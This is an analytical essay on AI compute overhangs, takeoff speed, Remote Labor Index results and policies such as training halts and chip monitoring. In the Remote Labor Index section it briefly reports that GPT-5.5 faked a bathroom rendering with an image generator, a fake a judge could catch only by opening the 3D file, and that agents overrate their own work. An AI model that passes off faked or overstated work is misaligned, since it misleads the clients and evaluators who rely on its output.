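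The faster fall in loss covers less than a year and only some of the 13 models in the data. Loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so loss falling seven times as fast does not mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall.

AI researchers may have contributed, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. According to Greg Brockman, the company's president, its March 2026 model, the first after pretraining worked again, combined two years of research that had come to fruition together. OpenAI could then quickly make its runs larger with chips it had acquired in the meantime. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat". If it is right, OpenAI's engineers were using up a training overhang, and the loss will fall more slowly once the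 runs are large enough to use all those chips.

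## Whether early investment removes the overhang or changes its form

If gw is right, OpenAI built up a training overhang during a period of very heavy investment, which we would not expect from Christiano's argument about early spending. That would mean buying chips alone does not shrink the training overhang.

### Two worlds with the same discovery

In two hypothetical worlds, researchers discover the same way to build a human-level model. The developer has 100,000 H100e of chips in the small world and 10 million in the large one, equal to about half of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. In both worlds, training the model takes 50,000 H100e for 100 days. Each H100e can then run two human-equivalent workers, near the middle of the range given earlier for Anthropic's fleet.

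| | Small world | Large world |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 100,000 H100e | 10 million H100e |
| Share of the chips that the training run takes | 50% | 0.5% |
| Workers in the first month | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Possible size of the next run, without new chips | 2 times | 200 times |
| Time for new chips to double the fleet | About 8 months | About 8 months |
| Time to reach 10,000 units | About 4 years | None |

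The last two rows assume that the stock of chips triples every year, as it did in 2025. At that pace, the small world needs ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or 4.2 years, to catch up. If better algorithms also let each chip run three times as many workers every year, the small world reaches 20 million workers in 2.1 years. A human-level model would attract more investment, but a new chip factory takes years to build, so the small world probably could not skip most of this period. With early investment, the same growth takes about a month instead of two to four years.

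Buying the extra chips did not lower the 200 in the table. Suppose the large world's developer had always trained on half of its chips. If the method was known and only scale was missing, the developer would have done the 50-unit run when it owned 100 units. The human-level model would then have arrived in the small world's conditions, as Christiano would hope. But if the method was unknown, the developer would have been doing 5,000-unit runs with worse methods, and its first run with the new method could be 100 times larger than a human-level model needs. As in Sandberg's argument, the result depends on whether compute or insight is scarce.

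### Turning serving chips to training

The 200-fold figure also assumes that chips bought to serve customers can train a model. Most can, since Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do both. But chips training one model have to combine their updates to the weights after every step, which copies of a model serving different customers don't need to do.

Suppose a developer spreads the training of a trillion-parameter model over several sites. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 2 terabytes of corrections per step, which takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the run covers 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, at 50 million tokens per step, the schedule allows only about 22 seconds for each step, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. A link 100 times faster would cut the exchange to 1.6 seconds. A company can build such links between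 a few big sites, and Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. Connecting hundreds of small sites near customers this way would be much harder.

Sites can also exchange corrections less often. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site takes about 500 steps alone before the sites combine their results. The 160-second exchange in the example above would then happen once every three hours. The original experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about models with a trillion. For reinforcement learning, the sites that generate attempts don't need fast links, because they only send text to the site that updates the weights.

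Large campuses make distance less of a problem. The Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses had roughly 670,000 H100e by mid-2026. If Anthropic cleared the campus of other work, it alone could do a run of 2.3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, about 23 times as large as a 10^26 run. The limits on using inference chips for training matter more for chips scattered around the world. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2023) notes that training depends on specialised hardware much more than inference does, so there may be many GPUs that could run a model but could not have trained it.

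A chip that is training cannot also run workers. If the large world's developer used its whole fleet for a 100-day training run, it would give up two billion days of human-level work. The two overhangs use the same chips, so adding them together would count those chips twice.

### The difference between successive models

The reply from Christiano's side is that the fleet is already working. Let N be the number of human-level workers that the fleet can run, and f the fraction of their output that the previous model already produced on the same chips. The arrival of the new model then adds

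N × (1 − f)

If f is 0.9, the large world gains the work of 2 million people, not 20 million, and the small world gains the work of 20,000. In both worlds, the chips do 11 percent more work than they did a month earlier. A larger fleet increases the absolute gain, but not the gain relative to what AI was already doing.

Finnveden's post gives a reason to expect many weak workers before the first strong one. In 2023 the world's GPUs and TPUs could do about 4 × 10^21 operations per second. Finnveden assumed that at least a quarter of this capacity would run human-level AI if it existed, and estimated how fast that quarter could run the largest model it could have trained in a year under the Chinchilla rule. The model would have about 11 trillion parameters, and the chips could produce about 23 million tokens per second with it, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. A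 smaller model would need less compute per token, so this is roughly the minimum number of copies for any model that the world could train in this way.

A rate of 23 million tokens per second is 2,300 tokens per second for each of the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies. If the work adds up, AI would match these people's research once a token was worth 1/2,300 of a second of one person's thinking. Finnveden concludes that when AI first contributes more to AI research than humans do, its individual thoughts will still be mediocre. It will make up for this by thinking for a long time, dividing tasks into small pieces, or producing many solutions and picking one.

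A commenter on the post offered what they called weak evidence for this. A leading system on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix, or about 11 working days of human thought. Another reader doubted that models like o1 fit the description, because extra inference seemed to improve their reasoning, not just lengthen it. Finnveden answered that a weak model reasoning for a very long time still counts as a lot of mediocre thinking.

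devrandom suggested that building AGI from a cluster of weaker components might reduce the overhang. If developers first reach human level this way, there will be fewer workers. With ten components per worker, the large world would start with 2 million workers.

Part of the dispute is about when takeoff begins. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* pointed out that Bostrom discussed fast and slow takeoffs as happening after AGI exists, whereas in Christiano's view takeoff is under way before then. Measuring from AGI therefore leaves out most of the gradual part, though that part may also be short. Davidson's economic model has about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human work, weighted by its value, and AI that can do all of it.

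### When one skill is missing

Finnveden's argument assumes that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. He acknowledges in a footnote to the post that, without this assumption, people might do nearly all AI research until the models "finally get it" and then overtake them by a huge margin.

A simple calculation shows how fleet size affects this. Suppose that 10,000 people do some kind of work, and that AI can do a fraction a of every piece of it while a person has to do the rest. However many copies are available, the total output is at most

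10,000 ÷ (1 − a)

workers' worth. That is 100,000 workers at 90 percent, 200,000 at 95 percent and a million at 99 percent. When a reaches 100 percent, only the chips limit output.

In the small world, a model that can do 95 percent of the work produces as much as a human-level model would, because the chips can run only 200,000 workers. In the large world, being able to do the last 5 percent raises output from the equivalent of 200,000 workers to that of 20 million. A bigger fleet therefore makes the last missing skill more valuable, and f can be close to zero even though the old model was good at almost everything.

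This jump would not happen in every occupation. If each of the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States could supply the missing 5 percent, they could keep 1.9 billion AI workers busy, far more than the large world's fleet has the chips to run. The jump is a danger in work that few people can do, most importantly AI research.

Current models seem able to do most of a task but not all of it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick still finds important areas within many tasks where the model is well behind people. These gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

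Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's capability index, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

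### A method that needs little training

Some people who expect a fast takeoff think language models will never supply the missing skills. They expect somebody to find a different method, closer to how the human brain learns, that could reach human level from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. Their main evidence is that a fairly small genome specifies the brain, and the same design has learned to farm, do physics and build rockets. They expect the method to look unimportant until perhaps two years, or perhaps much less, before it overtakes people.

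If they are right, years of large training runs would not have used up the training overhang, because the new method would start small. Suppose it needed one unit of chips for 100 days instead of 50. The large world's developer could still make its next run 10,000 times larger, however much it had already spent on training language models. The continuity reply would also be weaker, since the fleet would have been running language models rather than slightly worse versions of the new system.

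Critics object, as Christiano would, that a worse version of the method should come first and attract attention. The reply is that progress is slow only if something holds it up, and it is hard to see what would once the basic method works. Another objection is that the method may need too much memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of more than seven GB200 racks, far more than a graphics card has. But nobody knows whether a machine would need a byte for every synapse, or whether chips designed for language models would suit a very different method.

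The compute estimate is very speculative, but if it is correct, the companies' fleets matter much less. The small world's 100,000 H100e have about the processing power of 300,000 high-end gaming cards, so if one card could run a human-level system, even the small world could run hundreds of thousands of copies on the first day. Heavy investment would still multiply that number, but holding back investment would not prevent a sudden start.

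### What the Remote Labor Index shows

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, such as 3D models, animations, floor plans and web apps. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

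Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives those for November.

| Model | Share of projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
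| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than 16-fold in just over a year, doubling about every three months. The near doubling from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 continued this trend rather than suddenly breaking from slow progress, which supports Christiano's side. But when a score keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as all the earlier progress combined. By this measure f was about 0.5, not 0.9. If a human-level model improved on its predecessor by as much, about half of the large world's 20 million workers would be new.

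A smooth trend also doesn't require large underlying improvements. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a client rejects it if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 92.5 percent of the time completes 21 percent of projects, while one that does so 95.7 percent of the time completes about 41 percent. A modest gain in reliability can thus double the number of completed projects, which is a milder version of the argument about the last missing skill.

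The index gives some evidence that models have many separate gaps rather than lacking a single such skill. Models still fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, yet they finish in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours. A model's success rate does not fall as the time a person would need rises. Developers would probably close these gaps at different times.

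But some weaknesses affect many kinds of project. Agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and they are still poor at operating professional software. The Center for AI Safety ran into the same problems when it built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. After calibration on older models, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a bathroom rendering, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file. If a new model became much better at using software and checking its work, its score could rise on many projects at once.

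A doubled score would not necessarily double what a fleet produces. According to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), Fable 5.2 is worth using only at high effort, where it is very expensive. O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) cites test results in which it wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model and took 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. If Opus 5.5 used about as many tokens as the median model and both models needed the same computation per token, a fleet that switched entirely from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 would complete only about half as many acceptable projects. Its owner would do better to keep the older model for any work that model could already do.

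Costs on the index support the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If every project had reached its limit, each acceptable result would have cost about $600 with Opus 4.8 and about $950 with Fable 5. The average project is worth about $600. Most projects finished below the limit, so the true costs were lower, but these cost estimates exclude the human time needed to find the acceptable results among the failures.

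The earlier scores also rose partly because the testers gave the agents better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work. A score of 41.3 percent still means that most projects fail, and a freelance commission with a written brief is much smaller than a job. The index cannot show how a new kind of AI would arrive, though a 16-fold rise makes it less likely that language models are close to a low limit on what they can do.

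### What a halt in training would do

Suppose a developer with 10 million H100e trains on half of them, so it could only double its largest run. Governments then forbid larger runs for two years, but chip makers keep selling. If the fleet triples every year, it reaches 90 million H100e by the end of the halt, and the developer's next run could be 18 times as large as its last. Hadshar and Lintz warned about this danger.

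Without the halt, the developer would have used half of the new chips in bigger runs, keeping its training overhang at a factor of two, but its fleet would still have grown to 90 million H100e. The halt therefore creates the extra training overhang, and it affects the fleet overhang by delaying the model. If a human-level model arrived at the end of the two years instead of the beginning, and took the same compute to run, it could start with 180 million workers instead of 20 million. The 18-fold jump in training compute would also make it a larger improvement on the frozen models than an ordinary successor would have been.

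A halt would probably also slow chip sales. Customers pay for more capacity partly because models keep improving, and developers would no longer need chips for larger runs. If the fleet grew only 1.5-fold per year, it would reach 22.5 million H100e, enough for 45 million workers.

The frozen models could still perform somewhat better, since their owners could spend the new capacity on more inference per task. Ruiloba Portilla states that nine times as much inference improves performance about as much as five times as much training, until the model's performance plateaus. He concludes that limits on training compute remain useful but should leave a margin for these gains.

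The limits he studied come from MIRI's proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, ban further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23, and require approval and oversight for runs above 10^22. Under the earlier assumptions, 290 H100e could complete a 10^24-operation run in 100 days. Nearly every chip in a modern fleet would then have no lawful use in large training runs, but could still run existing models.

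MIRI's draft covers those chips too. It would have countries move AI chips from any cluster larger than 16 H100e into registered facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. The main purpose is to stop anyone from training in secret on chips that supposedly serve customers. Monitoring would not make the fleet smaller, but it could let governments see when an owner loaded an unapproved model and intervene before the model was running across the whole fleet.

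Another proposal is to build chips that can run models but cannot train them. If the large world's serving fleet consisted of such chips, its developer could not turn it into a training cluster. The training overhang would be much smaller, but the same 20 million workers could start within a month. The chips could probably also help with reinforcement learning by generating attempts that other chips would use to train the model.

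To shrink the fleet overhang itself, governments would have to limit the number of chips, as Sandberg suggested in 2010 when he proposed slowing Moore's law. Such a limit would be harder to agree on than a limit on training, because only a few companies do the largest training runs, but a chip limit would leave everyone who uses today's models with less capacity.
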